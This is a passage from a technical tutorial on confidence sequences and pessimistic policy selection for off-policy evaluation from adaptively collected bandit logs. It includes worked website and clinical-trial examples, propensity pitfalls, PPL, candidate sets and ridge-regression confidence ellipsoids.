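They also give a bound with a closed formula. Let ξ = φ/(1 + k), let ξ̂ be the average of the earlier ξ's, capped at 1/(1 + k), and let ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, which is about λ²/2 for small λ. With predictable stakes between 0 and 1, the lower bound is

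[ Σ λξ − ln(1/α) − Σ (ξ − ξ̂)² ψ(λ) ] / Σ λ/(1 + k),

or 0 if that is negative. The sums run over rounds. The penalty consists of a fixed charge, ln(1/α), and one that grows with the squared prediction errors.

The proof needs only a lower bound on ξ − ξ̂. Let b be this difference, which is at least −1, and let d be ξ̂ minus the true mean of ξ. The value of d is fixed before the round. Each round multiplies the wealth behind the formula by exp(λd) · exp(λb − b²ψ(λ)). Because b ≥ −1, the second exponential is at most 1 + λb. Since b averages −d, the product averages at most exp(λd) · (1 − λd), which never exceeds 1.

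The closed-form bound gives up some wealth by replacing a linear bet with something smaller. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the betting bound was tighter than the closed form, with and without a reward predictor. The closed form is easier to program and analyse, but the betting bound is the better choice for a team that wants to switch as early as it safely can.

### Choosing k and the stake

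A larger k lets the predictor remove more variance but requires smaller bets. The table shows both effects for the website example, with r̂ = 0.7 for B and a test of m = 0.5.

| k | Variance of φ | Upper limit on the stake | Most that one round can multiply the wealth by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.01 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 1.4 |

Over a long run, raising k from 0 to 3.5 cuts the data needed for a given width by a factor of nearly three. In a short run, the same change can hurt because the wealth has to reach 20 in many small steps. Above 3.5, the cap no longer binds in this example, so raising k further only shrinks the bets.

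Waudby-Smith and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated policies with values of 0.6 and 0.1 and rewards that were easy to predict. They compared plain importance weighting with k = 1 and k = 2, and the larger k gave wider bounds at first and narrower bounds later. These simulations favour the predictor by design. Karampatziakis and colleagues used a trained predictor on the digit data, with a slightly different construction. It greatly improved the lower bound but made the upper bound somewhat worse. They got most of both benefits by splitting the initial wealth between bets with the predictor and bets without it, which is a sensible precaution when the predictor's quality is unknown.

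Any k is valid if it is predictable. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest half of a guessed upper bound on most of the weights, the median of past weights, or the value that would have given the tightest bound so far. The median can disable the predictor, as it does for the website's candidate, which disagrees with 80% of the logged actions and so has a median weight of 0.

The recommended default for the stake is nearly the same as for ordinary bounded rewards, with a cap of c/(k + m) and c between 1/4 and 3/4. The analyst should estimate the variance on the same scale as the quantity in the bet. The choice of c matters little in the long run, because the stakes eventually fall below the cap.

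### Following the variance, not the largest weight

Many older bounds for logged data depend on the largest possible weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial that gives a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group. For the policy that treats everyone, nearly all treated patients have weight 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000.

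Suppose one patient in a thousand is in the high-risk group. The average squared weight is then 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 6, so after 10,000 patients the standard error of the average weighted reward is at most 0.025. At the same sample size, Hoeffding's inequality with a range of 1,000 gives a penalty of 12.2, even though the true value lies between 0 and 1. A bound that adapts to the observed variance can be computed without knowing that weights of 1,000 are possible.

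In about 99% of such trials, none of the 10,000 patients is both high-risk and treated. When one is and does well, that patient multiplies the betting wealth by about 51 at a stake of 0.05 and k = 0, which alone can be enough to cross the threshold of 20. In the closed form, the same patient adds 50 to the sum of λξ but about 1,290 to the squared-error term, and if this happens early, the lower bound may stay at zero for a very long time. Both bounds remain valid, but a team should know if its switch depends on one patient, which it can check by logging the largest contributions to the wealth.

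### A gated deployment with numbers

The team in the website example wants to know whether the candidate beats the incumbent. It could compute a separate confidence sequence for each, at α/2, and wait until they no longer overlap. Betting on the difference directly avoids splitting α. Since the incumbent produced the log, its reward in each round is R itself, and the difference in that round is

θ = wR − R = (w − 1)R.

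The value θ is 4 after a response to B, −1 after a response to A, and 0 if the visitor doesn't respond. Its average is the true difference, 0.16. To test a difference of d, the team multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(θ − d) after each visitor. Since θ is never below −1 and d is never above 1, any fixed stake λ below 1/2 keeps the wealth positive for every d.

The team sets λ = 0.1 and α = 0.05 before it starts and checks the results after every 100 visitors. In the test of zero difference, each response to B multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each response to A multiplies it by 0.9. The counts below are invented to be typical of the assumed response rates.

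| Visitors | Responses to B | Responses to A | Estimated difference | Wealth against zero | Lower bound | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 38 | 0.220 | 2.8 | −0.197 | No |
| 200 | 30 | 78 | 0.210 | 6.5 | −0.056 | No |
| 300 | 42 | 121 | 0.157 | 4.0 | −0.054 | No |
| 400 | 57 | 160 | 0.170 | 10.2 | −0.017 | No |
| 500 | 70 | 200 | 0.160 | 12.0 | −0.010 | No |
| 600 | 85 | 239 | 0.168 | 30.5 | 0.007 | Yes |

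The gate opens at the sixth check, when the lower bound is only just above zero. The team therefore has good evidence that the candidate is better but very little about how much better. A fixed-sample lower bound, set 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, would already have been 0.017 after 200 visitors, but its guarantee does not hold under repeated checks.

The stake λ strongly affects how quickly the wealth grows. At the assumed response rates, the wealth takes about 600 visitors to reach 20 with λ = 0.1 and about 1,100 with λ = 0.02. With stakes close to 1/2, the wealth shrinks towards zero, and the gate will probably never open even though the candidate is better. A team that doesn't know the right stake can use a rule from Karampatziakis and colleagues, which divides the sum of the past θ's by that sum plus the sum of their squares. Here the rule's stake settles at about 0.057,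 and with a constant stake of that size the wealth reaches 20 after about 570 visitors.

If the incumbent is still learning, R measures the version running at the time. To compare the candidate with one frozen version, the team computes weights w₁ for the candidate and w₂ for the frozen version. Waudby-Smith and colleagues then use θ = w₁R − 1 + w₂(1 − R), which is also never below −1 and whose mean is the candidate's value minus the frozen version's. This formula works for any two policies that the log covers.

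After the switch, the candidate becomes the policy that collects the data. If it shows B to every visitor, the new log will contain no data on A, and the next gate can't evaluate any policy that uses A. Showing A to 5% of visitors would lower the average reward by 0.01 but let the next gate evaluate those policies. In that case, the team should evaluate the 95/5 policy from the start, since that is the policy it will deploy.

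### Propensities that are missing, wrong or zero

If an action's true propensity is e but the log records e′, the action's contribution to the estimate is off by a factor of e/e′, and more data will not correct it. Suppose a candidate policy always chooses an action with a mean reward of 0.5 and a true propensity of 0.014. If the system rounds propensities to two decimals, the log records 0.01, the weights are 40% too large, and the estimate converges to 0.70. The lower bound will then almost certainly exceed the true value eventually. Rounding 0.006 up to 0.01 shrinks the estimate instead, which is safe for a lower bound but may prevent the candidate from ever being approved. A propensity of 0.004 rounds to zero, which leaves the weight undefined.

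Propensities can also be wrong when a later stage of the system, such as a stock filter or a fallback rule, overrides the bandit's choice. The logged probability is then for an action the user may never have seen. The system should log the probability of the final action, at full precision, when it takes that action.

The log offers a partial check on the propensities. If they are correct, the weights w average 1, so Karampatziakis and colleagues place a second bet on w − 1 alongside the bet on the reward. In simulations of 1,000 sequences, this brought coverage close to the nominal 95%, whereas the version without it was more conservative. The second bet alone tests the propensities. If wealth that is multiplied by 1 + λ(w − 1) at each step reaches 1/α, the logged propensities are probably wrong. In the rounding example, the weights average 1.4. Errors on different actions can offset each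 other in this average, so it also helps to compare the number of times the system took each action with the sum of that action's logged propensities.

If nobody recorded the propensities, an analyst may still be able to treat each type of case separately. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes this for a stratified experiment. The analyst computes a confidence sequence within each stratum and combines them using the proportions in the target population. The result stays valid under any predictable allocation, but the analyst must divide α among the strata, and the experiment must keep sampling all of them. This approach soon becomes impractical with many contexts and actions.

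A deterministic algorithm such as UCB leaves the weights of the actions it does not choose undefined, but some systems still log a propensity of 1 for the chosen action. The average weight then falls below 1 because the log omits the actions the candidate would have chosen instead. With k = 0 and non-negative rewards, these missing actions count as zero reward, so the lower bound is still valid but may be far too low. Capping large weights likewise keeps the lower bound valid when k = 0, but with a reward predictor it can bias φ upwards.

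### Actions that change later contexts

The average of wR estimates the average reward the candidate policy would receive in the logged contexts. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore require that contexts and reward distributions not depend on earlier actions or rewards. Contexts may depend on earlier contexts, which allows for seasonal patterns and trends.

Suppose a shop's current policy rarely offers discounts and the candidate policy often does. Frequent discounts may teach customers to wait for them, but the log contains only customers who have learned that discounts are rare. The confidence sequence still covers a well-defined quantity, the value of using the candidate for one step at a time in the situations the current policy created. Estimating the value of running the candidate permanently is a different, multi-step problem.

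The team cannot detect the problem from the confidence sequence, because its coverage of the one-step value is unaffected. The first sign is often that rewards after the switch fall below the bound. If the same users return, the team can check earlier whether the randomly chosen action at one visit predicts the context at the next.

### Values that drift

Like the earlier betting bounds, both bounds given so far assume that the candidate's value is constant. Waudby-Smith and colleagues ran a simulation in which the value changed abruptly at round 1,000. The betting sequence was tight before the change but stopped covering the average value after it.

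Under drift they bound the candidate's average value over rounds 1 to t instead. With a single constant stake, the exponential wealth behind the closed form depends on the data only through the sum of the ξ's and V, the sum of the squared errors (ξ − ξ̂)². It therefore tests the average value directly, without needing to know the value in each round. Averaging this wealth over many stakes gives a mixture bound that needs numerical root-finding. A stitched version has a formula. With V replaced by 1 if it is smaller, and ℓ = 2 ln(ln V + 1) + ln(1.65/α), the lower bound is

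(1 + k) · [ average ξ − ( √(2.13 ℓV + 1.76 ℓ²) + 1.33 ℓ ) / t ].

The published statement of this bound has ℓ² in the last term where the proof gives ℓ, and Molitor repeats the square. The squared version is valid but can be much wider. In the website example with k = 3.5, the penalty after 10,000 rounds is about 0.046 with ℓ and 0.074 with ℓ². The ℓ² penalty is as wide as the one the ℓ formula gives without a reward predictor. In the simulations, the mixture bound was much tighter than the stitched bound, even though its width shrinks slightly more slowly in theory.

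The same approach works for the difference between two policies, and the gate opens when the candidate has been better *on average so far*. In one simulation, the candidate was ahead in several periods before its average first overtook the other policy's at round 2,037, and the test rejected shortly afterwards. A candidate with a large early lead can also pass the gate after it has become the worse policy. A team that expects drift can start a new sequence at dates set in advance, each with its own share of α, and require the lower bound from the most recent sequence to be above zero before switching.

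## Choosing among many policies from adaptive logs

A team often wants to choose the best of many candidate policies. The penalty must then be large enough that the bounds hold for every candidate at once and at every sample size at which the team might act.

A method can be valid at every stopping time without being valid for all candidates simultaneously, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that 100 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and a team runs a separate 5% confidence sequence for each. Every sequence is valid at every stopping time, yet on average up to five candidates may pass the gate by mistake. Conversely, a bound can hold simultaneously for a whole class of policies at round 10,000 but guarantee nothing if the team stops at round 8,000.

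### How Pessimistic Policy Learning measures uncertainty

Pessimistic Policy Learning (PPL), the method of Jin and colleagues, applies to a class of policies at one sample size T. Each policy π assigns one action to each context. PPL picks the policy with the highest Q̂(π) − βV(π), where Q̂(π) is the augmented estimate (AIPW) described earlier and V(π) measures how well the log covers the policy.

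Let e(t) be the propensity of the action that π would have taken in round t. V(π) is the largest of three quantities:

| Part of V(π) | Formula | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sample deviation | (1/T) · √( Σ 1/e(t)² ), summed over rounds where the logged action was π's | Noise in the rewards, given the actions taken |
| Population deviation | (1/T) · √( Σ 1/e(t) ), summed over all rounds | The same noise, averaged over the actions the logger might have taken |
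| Higher-order deviation | (1/T) · ( Σ 1/e(t)³ )^(1/4), summed over all rounds | How much the sample deviation varies with the luck of the action draws |

If the propensity is a constant e, the population deviation is 1/√(eT), and the sample deviation is usually close to it. The higher-order deviation is (eT)^(−3/4), which is smaller once eT exceeds 1. V(π) is therefore roughly one over the square root of the number of rounds in which the logger took π's action.

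Using the sample deviation alone would be dangerous. Suppose a policy relies on an action with a propensity of 0.0001, and the log has 1,000 rounds. There is a 90% chance that the logger never took the action, in which case the sample deviation is zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The population deviation is 3.2 and the higher-order deviation is 5.6, so even a modest β rules the policy out.

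A single tiny propensity can do the same. In a log of 10,000 rounds, one round with a propensity of one in a million raises the higher-order deviation to 3.2, even though the logger almost certainly took another action in that round. A propensity of zero in any round excludes the policy. In their practical algorithm, Jin and colleagues drop the higher-order part and add the other two parts.

V(π) contains no rewards, so a good reward predictor makes Q̂(π) less noisy but does not change the penalty. The betting and empirical-Bernstein bounds described earlier, by contrast, adapt to the observed variance.

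### What a rich policy class costs

A class may contain infinitely many policies, such as every rule of the form "show B to visitors older than c", so we can't divide α by the number of policies. Jin and colleagues instead measure the size of the class by its *Natarajan dimension* d, the number of contexts in the largest set that the class shatters. The class shatters a set of contexts if we can assign two different actions to each context so that, for every way of picking one of the two in each context, some policy in the class makes exactly those picks.

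The age rules have d = 1, because no such rule shows B to the younger of two visitors and A to the older. A finite class of m policies has d ≤ log₂ m, because shattering d contexts requires 2^d different policies.

With K actions, the multiplier β depends on the complexity term

C = √( d · ln(TK²) + ln(16/α) ).

β must be at least 10√2 · C for a fixed logging policy and at least 67 · (ln T)^(a/2) · C for an adaptive one, with the same C in both. The constant a ≥ 1 sets the lower limit on the propensities, exp(−(ln T)^a), which is 1/T when a = 1.

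These multipliers are by-products of the proofs and do not measure the loss that adaptivity causes. In the website example, the logging policy shows B to 20% of visitors, and d is 1 for the class that contains only "always A" and "always B". After 10,000 visitors, at α = 0.05 and a = 1, the multiplier β is 57 for a fixed logging policy and about 820 for an adaptive one.

V is 0.011 for always A and 0.022 for always B. With β = 57, the penalties are 0.64 and 1.28, and PPL picks A, although the estimates would typically favour B by 0.20, or about ten standard errors. It would pick B with any β below about 18. With the same propensities, PPL would switch to B after about 118,000 visitors using the fixed-policy multiplier and after about 63 million using the adaptive one. So an oversized β affects the reported bound and also biases the choice towards whatever the logger did most often.

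### The best policy's overlap sets the limit

By the 2R(π*) argument, PPL's loss is at most 2βV(π*) with probability at least 1 − α. If the best policy's actions keep a propensity of at least c, this bound shrinks like √(d/(cT)), up to logarithmic factors. Comparable guarantees for greedy learning replace c with the smallest propensity of *any* action.

The propensities may also fall over time. If the best policy's actions have propensities of at least c · t^(−γ) in round t, for some γ between 0 and 1, the limit shrinks like √(d/T^(1−γ)). The other actions' propensities can fall much faster without affecting this rate.

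Jin and colleagues also give a lower bound, which they derive from an earlier result on greedy learning. Once the log is large enough relative to d, every learning method has some problem on which its average loss is at least

0.12 · √( d/(cT) ) for a fixed logging policy, and

0.12 · √( d(1 − γ)/(c · T^(1−γ)) ) for an adaptive one.

The sum of c · t^(−γ) over T rounds is about c · T^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), so both expressions are 0.12 · √(d/n*), where n* is the expected number of times the logger takes the best policy's action at the guaranteed propensities. When n* is small, every algorithm does poorly on at least one problem.

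The upper and lower bounds have matching rates but very different sizes. For the website's best policy after 10,000 visitors, the lower bound is 0.0027 and the upper bound, 2βV(π*), is 2.56, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

### Choosing β in practice

Since the theoretical multipliers are so large, Jin and colleagues choose β by cross-validation. They divide the log into consecutive blocks, because ordinary cross-validation shuffles the data and would let later rounds influence a policy tested on earlier ones. For each candidate β, they learn a policy from the first block and estimate its value on the later ones, then learn from the first two blocks, and so on through three quarters of the blocks. They keep the β with the highest average estimate, but offer no theory for this procedure.

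Setting β by cross-validation may lead to a good policy, but Q̂(π) − βV(π) is then no longer a lower bound with a known error level. To get such a bound, the team can learn the policy from the log up to some round and compute a confidence sequence for that policy from later rounds only. Because the policy depends only on the earlier data, the team doesn't need to split α across the policy class. This bounds the chosen policy's value, but not how far that value falls below the best policy's.

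The search for the best policy is also approximate. Existing software finds decision trees that maximise a sum over rounds, but the penalty contains square roots of sums. Jin and colleagues replace each square root with a straight line that touches it at the current policy and lies above it elsewhere:

V(π) ≤ V(π₀)/2 + V(π)²/(2V(π₀)),

where V is now the sample or population deviation and π₀ is the current policy. Each V(π)² is a sum over rounds, so the software can handle it. The algorithm starts from the greedy policy and repeats the search until the policy stops changing or it has made about 50 passes. The result may be only a local optimum, and any shortfall from the highest possible score adds to the limit on the loss.

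They tested the method on logs from Thompson sampling, with ten arms and two context features. The sampler assumed that rewards were linear in the features, which was true in one setting and false in two others. Some logs had no floor under the propensities, and others had floors of T^(−0.2)/10, T^(−0.5)/10 or T^(−0.8)/10. Each configuration had 200 runs, with β between 0.1 and 10. For such logs, the adaptive theorem would require β to be at least in the hundreds.

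When the linear assumption was true, PPL outperformed greedy learning under every floor, and the choice of β mattered little. The gap was widest with the T^(−0.5)/10 floor, where the greedy policy got worse as the log grew. When the assumption was false, PPL still outperformed greedy learning with a suitable β, but it was more sensitive to that choice. Five-block cross-validation came close to the best β tested.

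In separate simulations, they set the propensities by hand. When the logger rarely took the best arms, both methods did poorly. When it alternated between favouring good and bad arms, a small β helped, but a large one made the results worse.

They also converted 33 classification datasets from the public repository OpenML into bandit problems. Each class became an arm, and the reward was 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, plus a little noise. With a cross-validated β, PPL beat greedy learning on many of the datasets, most clearly under the T^(−0.5)/10 and T^(−0.8)/10 floors. The two were about equal under the highest floor, T^(−0.2)/10. These experiments support using pessimism to choose a policy, but they do not test coverage.

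### Extending the guarantee to several dates

PPL's theorems hold at a single T fixed in advance. A team that reviews the log on J preset dates can use an error level of α/J for each review, which replaces ln(16/α) in C with ln(16J/α). In the website example, twelve dates increase β by only 7%. If the log has no planned end, the team can review it at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, with an error level of α/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th review. These levels add up to at most α.

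The guarantee still doesn't cover rounds between the reviews. According to Waudby-Smith and colleagues, practical inference that holds uniformly over a family of policies is an open problem.

### A candidate set that is valid at all times

For a finite list of m policies, Molitor meets both demands by giving each policy a two-sided confidence sequence with error level α/m. All the sequences then hold simultaneously, at all times, with probability at least 1 − α. At any time, the *candidate set* contains every policy whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.

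As long as every confidence sequence contains its policy's true value, the best policy is never eliminated. Its upper bound is at least its true value, which is at least every other policy's true value. Its upper bound is therefore at least every lower bound. The team stops when only one policy remains. It can also act earlier on the pessimistic choice, which is always in the set because it has the highest lower bound.

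Molitor splits each policy's α/m between its lower and upper bounds, but this is more cautious than necessary if one policy is strictly best. Keeping that policy in the set requires only that its own upper bound and the lower bounds of the other m − 1 policies hold. Each of these m one-sided bounds can therefore have an error level of α/m.

The intervals use the stitched bound of Waudby-Smith and colleagues from the previous section, with the same constants. The unnecessary square on the last ℓ widens the intervals more when there are many policies, because ℓ contains ln m. The table shows the penalty for the always-B policy after 10,000 visitors, at α/(2m) per side and without a reward predictor.

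| Policies on the list | ℓ | Penalty with ℓ | Penalty with ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 0.103 | 0.135 |

Covering 1,000 policies instead of one makes the penalty about a third larger with the corrected formula. Even a fairly rich class can be finite. With ten yes/no features and two actions, there are at most 16,000 decision trees of depth two. Covering all of them gives a penalty of 0.112 for always B, valid at all times. PPL's multiplier for the same class gives a penalty of at least 2.2, valid only at one date and for a fixed logging policy. The main obstacle to using confidence sequences here is computation, since the team has to update up to 16,000 of them.

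A team that plans to act on several policies might accept weaker protection. Waudby-Smith and colleagues mention a procedure, e-BY, that limits the expected share of reported intervals that miss their policy's true value, however strongly the intervals depend on each other. If the team selects 10 policies out of 100, each interval gets an error level of 10α/100 instead of α/100. The ordinary pessimistic rule selects only one policy, so its level stays at α/100 and e-BY gives it no advantage.

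### How long identification takes

Let Δ be the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. Molitor shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set shrinks to the best policy after a number of rounds of order

( ln m + ln ln(1/Δ) ) / Δ².

The intervals separate once they are narrower than the gap Δ, and their width shrinks like √( (ln ln t + ln m)/t ). Solving for t gives the rate, so doubling the number of policies m requires little extra data, while halving the gap takes roughly four times as much.

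This rate assumes that the accumulated variance of *every* policy grows no faster than the number of rounds. If some propensities fall like t^(−1/2), the slower narrowing described earlier can make the time grow like 1/Δ⁴. A bad policy that the logger rarely followed may then stay in the candidate set long after the best policy's value is well known, but the pessimistic rule can act without eliminating it.

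Molitor simulated how much stopping early reduces the data needed to choose among ten policies. For each of several target gaps between 0.02 and 0.20, a fixed-size design collected just enough data to identify the best policy with 90% probability. The true gap then ranged from one to three times the target, with 1,000 runs per setting. When the true gap was 1.25 times the target, the sequential method used about 20% less data on average than the fixed-size design. When it was two to three times the target, the method used about 60% to 80% less.

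Much of this reduction in sample size arises because the fixed-size study was planned for a gap smaller than the true one. Sample size scales roughly with 1/Δ², so a fixed-size study planned for the true gap could have been 36% smaller in the first case and 75% smaller if the true gap was twice the target. The sequential method achieves a good part of that reduction without needing the true gap in advance. Molitor fitted a reward predictor, but the simulations set k = 0, which removes it from the bound. Using a predictor might have reduced the sample sizes further.

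Molitor also reanalysed an adaptive experiment on misinformation with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight candidate policies assigned a single treatment to every user, and one of these treatments was the control (no intervention).

| Policy | Approximate round of elimination |
|---|---|
| Video training | 1,000 |
| AfricaCheck tips | 1,000 |
| Emotion suppression | 4,000 |
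| Deliberation nudge | 11,000 |
| Control | 13,000 |
| Accuracy nudge, pledge, Facebook tips | Never |

The original study found the accuracy nudge and Facebook tips most effective, and the method eliminated neither. It did not identify a single best policy, so a team using Molitor's stopping rule would still have been collecting data when the experiment ended. But the team could have dropped two treatments after less than a tenth of the experiment.

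The guarantee requires policy values to stay constant, and Molitor notes that novelty or fatigue could violate this. If the values drift, a policy that the method eliminated early may later become the best.

### When actions change the next state

In a multi-step problem, each action affects the state in which the next is taken, as when a doctor adjusts a patient's treatment at every visit. If episodes are short, the team can treat a whole episode as one round. The importance weight is then the product of the weights at each step, and the reward is the episode's total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The betting lower bound with k = 0 remains valid as long as earlier episodes do not affect where later ones start.

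The noise grows quickly with the number of steps. If the logger takes the target policy's action with probability 0.2 at each step, an episode that follows the target throughout has a weight of 125 after three steps and nearly ten million after ten. Waudby-Smith and colleagues list extending their methods to multi-step problems as another open problem.

Tabular problems have few enough states and actions to count every combination. *Rates for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) recovers the best possible worst-case rates for evaluation and learning in these problems when each logging policy depends on earlier episodes. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes one route to such rates. The idea is to imagine a tape of next states for each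 combination of step, state and action, like the rewards listed in advance in the earlier bandit argument.

Their simplest method finds the combination with the fewest visits, N, keeps only the first N transitions from every combination, and treats these as independent given N. But N may depend on the outcomes. For example, if a logger leaves a state after its first success there, N can be enough to work out exactly what happened. It is safer to keep a number of transitions fixed in advance, chosen so that every count will exceed it with high probability, because the first entries on each tape up to a fixed position are independent.

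They also bound the error without discarding data. For a single target policy, the main term adds up, over all steps, states and actions,

(probability that the target policy gets there) × √( variance of the value of the next state / number of visits ).

Only visits to places the target policy would go affect the bound, so the error again depends on how well the data overlap with that policy. The proof splits the error probability over every possible visit count, as in the earlier bandit example. The worst-case version of this bound is √H times the best possible, where H is the number of steps.

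Such guarantees require more than good exploration on average. Madhow and colleagues construct a logger that explores well half the time and badly the other half. For any estimator, some problem with such a logger makes the error exceed 1/2 with probability above 1/4. Their bounds therefore assume that every combination gets enough visits with high probability, an assumption the analyst can compare with the counts in the log.

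In simulations, an optimistic algorithm collected 10,000 datasets, and each was paired with a fresh dataset from the same sequence of policies. Errors were about equally large in the adaptive and fresh datasets. Estimates from the adaptive data appeared slightly too low for a poor target policy, but the evidence was weak because the confidence intervals for both averages included zero.

### Which method to use

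| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A finite list of policies, and the team may act at any time | A lower confidence sequence for each policy at its share of α; choose the highest |
| The same, but the team must know which policy is best before acting | Molitor's candidate set |
| A class too large to list, and one preset decision date | PPL with a cross-validated β, then a bound for the chosen policy from later rounds |
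| Episodes of a few steps | A lower confidence sequence on whole-episode weights |
| Longer episodes with few states and actions | A tabular estimate with bounds based on visit counts |

None of these methods can recover a good policy that the logger almost stopped trying. Suppose the website's algorithm has an unlucky start with B and then shows it to visitor t with probability 1/t. After a million visitors, it will have shown B about 14 times, and the population deviation for always B is 0.71, the same as after 1,000 visitors. Even with β = 1, the penalty exceeds B's value of 0.70, so PPL chooses A and loses 0.20 per visitor, however long the log becomes.

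The team won't know that B is the best policy, but it can see that the log no longer provides any information about B. With steady propensities, V(π) falls by about 29% each time the log doubles. If V(π) barely falls for a policy whose upper bound is still above the chosen policy's lower bound, the team needs new data. It could show B to 5% of the next 10,000 visitors and analyse those visitors separately, which would reduce V for always B to about 0.045. Pooling them with the old log would leave V at 0.70, because the old rounds with tiny propensities would still dominate the sum.

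## Setting the penalty for a linear reward model

In the website example, data on message A did not help evaluate message B. With a linear reward model, data on one option can help estimate the rewards of others. The model describes each option by d known numbers, its features φ, and assumes that the mean reward is θ·φ, the sum of the features weighted by unknown coefficients θ. For a language model, φ might be the vector that a frozen network computes from a prompt and a response. The guarantees below require features that are fixed before the rewards arrive, so they no longer apply if developers tune the network on the same rewards.

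Given n rewards r(i) with features φ(i), ridge regression estimates the coefficients by

V = ρI + Σ φ(i)φ(i)ᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(i)r(i).

V is the information matrix (a matrix here, unlike the V of earlier sections) and I is the identity. The ridge weight ρ > 0 pulls the estimate towards zero and makes V invertible. Most papers write it as λ. The lower confidence bound for an option with features φ is

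φ·θ̂ − β · u(φ), where u(φ) = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

is the norm of φ under the inverse of V.

### Counting the data behind a prediction

If each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for the rest, then V is diagonal and u(φ) is 1/√(N + ρ) for an option with N pulls. For any features, we can read 1/u(φ)² as the effective number of observations in the direction φ. When φ has length 1, this number includes ρ imaginary observations from the ridge weight.

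This count can be far below the number of responses in the log. Suppose a log has 100 responses with two features, perhaps length and detail, which always rise together, so that every response has features (0.71, 0.71). With ρ = 1:

| Features of the option | Effective observations | u(φ) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 101 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1.00 |

All 100 responses have a positive first feature, but the data can't separate its effect from that of the second.

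A policy's value is θ times its average features over the contexts, so if we know the distribution of contexts, we can apply the penalty to that average. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) point out in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* that the norm of the average is never larger than the average of the norms. A policy that picks (1, 0) in half the contexts and (0, 1) in the other half has average features (0.5, 0.5), with a norm of 0.07. Penalising each response separately gives an average norm of 0.71, ten times as much. Both penalties are valid, but the larger one may make us reject a policy that the data support well.

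### The self-normalised ellipsoid

The standard choice of β for adaptively collected data comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. Let ε(i) be the noise in reward i, and let S = Σ φ(i)ε(i). Substituting r(i) = θ·φ(i) + ε(i) into the ridge formula gives

θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹S − ρV⁻¹θ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error φ·(θ̂ − θ) is at most u(φ)(√(SᵀV⁻¹S) + √ρ‖θ‖). The normal mixture used earlier, now with a vector of stakes h, gives a probability bound on the first term in the sum. Bounding the second requires assuming a limit B on ‖θ‖.

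1. For unit sub-Gaussian noise and predictable features, exp(h·S − ½hᵀ(V − ρI)h) is a test supermartingale for every fixed h.
2. Averaging over h with a normal density of mean 0 and covariance I/ρ gives another test supermartingale.
3. Completing the square, as in one dimension, shows that this average equals √(ρᵈ/det V) · exp(½SᵀV⁻¹S).
4. By Ville's inequality, it stays below 1/α at all sample sizes with probability at least 1 − α.

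Taking logarithms and allowing for noise of scale σ gives

β = σ √( 2 ln(1/α) + ln(det V/ρᵈ) ) + √ρ · B.

With this β, the bounds hold simultaneously for every φ and every sample size. Equivalently, at every sample size, θ lies in an ellipsoid centred on θ̂ that is narrow in the directions with many effective observations. A pessimistic rule therefore does not need to split α among its options, however many there are.

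The term 2 ln(1/α) accounts for the error level, and the log-determinant accounts for the number of directions and the length of the run. Each new observation adds ln(1 + u(φ)²) to the log-determinant, with u(φ) computed before the update, so repeated examples of a familiar response barely increase β. The last term accounts for the bias from shrinking θ̂ towards zero.

A larger ρ lowers the log-determinant but raises the bias term. With ten features, 1,000 evenly spread observations and unit noise, raising ρ from 1 to 10 hardly changes the penalty if B = 1, but reduces it by about a quarter if B = 0.1. The analyst has to choose ρ and B before seeing the data.

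Two formulas in the paper have det(ρI)^(1/2) where the proof gives det(ρI)^(−1/2). The error has no effect at ρ = 1, but at ρ = 0.1 in the same example it reduces the noise part of β from 8.66 to 5.39. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári) has the correct exponent. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses the same mixture proof but states the bound for a single n, although the supermartingale makes it hold for all n simultaneously.

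### The price with ten features

The table gives the noise part of β for d = 10, n = 1,000, unit noise, features of length at most 1, ρ = 1 and α = 0.05. Including the bias term would add B to the ridge bounds.

| What the bound covers | β |
|---|---|
| One direction chosen in advance, fixed design, n = 1,000 only | 2.45 |
| The same, at every n up to 1,000 (α/1,000 each) | 4.45 |
| All directions, fixed design, n = 1,000 only | 5.19 |
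| The same, at every n up to 1,000 (α/1,000 each) | 7.05 |
| All directions, adaptive design, every n | 7.22 |

In a fixed design, the features don't depend on the rewards. For one direction, β is then √(2 ln(1/α)). For all directions, a standard tail bound for sums of squares gives √(d + 2√(d ln(1/α)) + 2 ln(1/α)). The last row uses the largest possible log-determinant, d ln(1 + n/(dρ)).

Moving from one direction to all of them adds 2.74 to β, and allowing for adaptivity and all times adds another 2.03. On this accounting, covering all directions raises β more. A rule that picks the best-looking option can exploit errors in any of the ten dimensions, and those errors combine to a length of about √10 even when each one is small.

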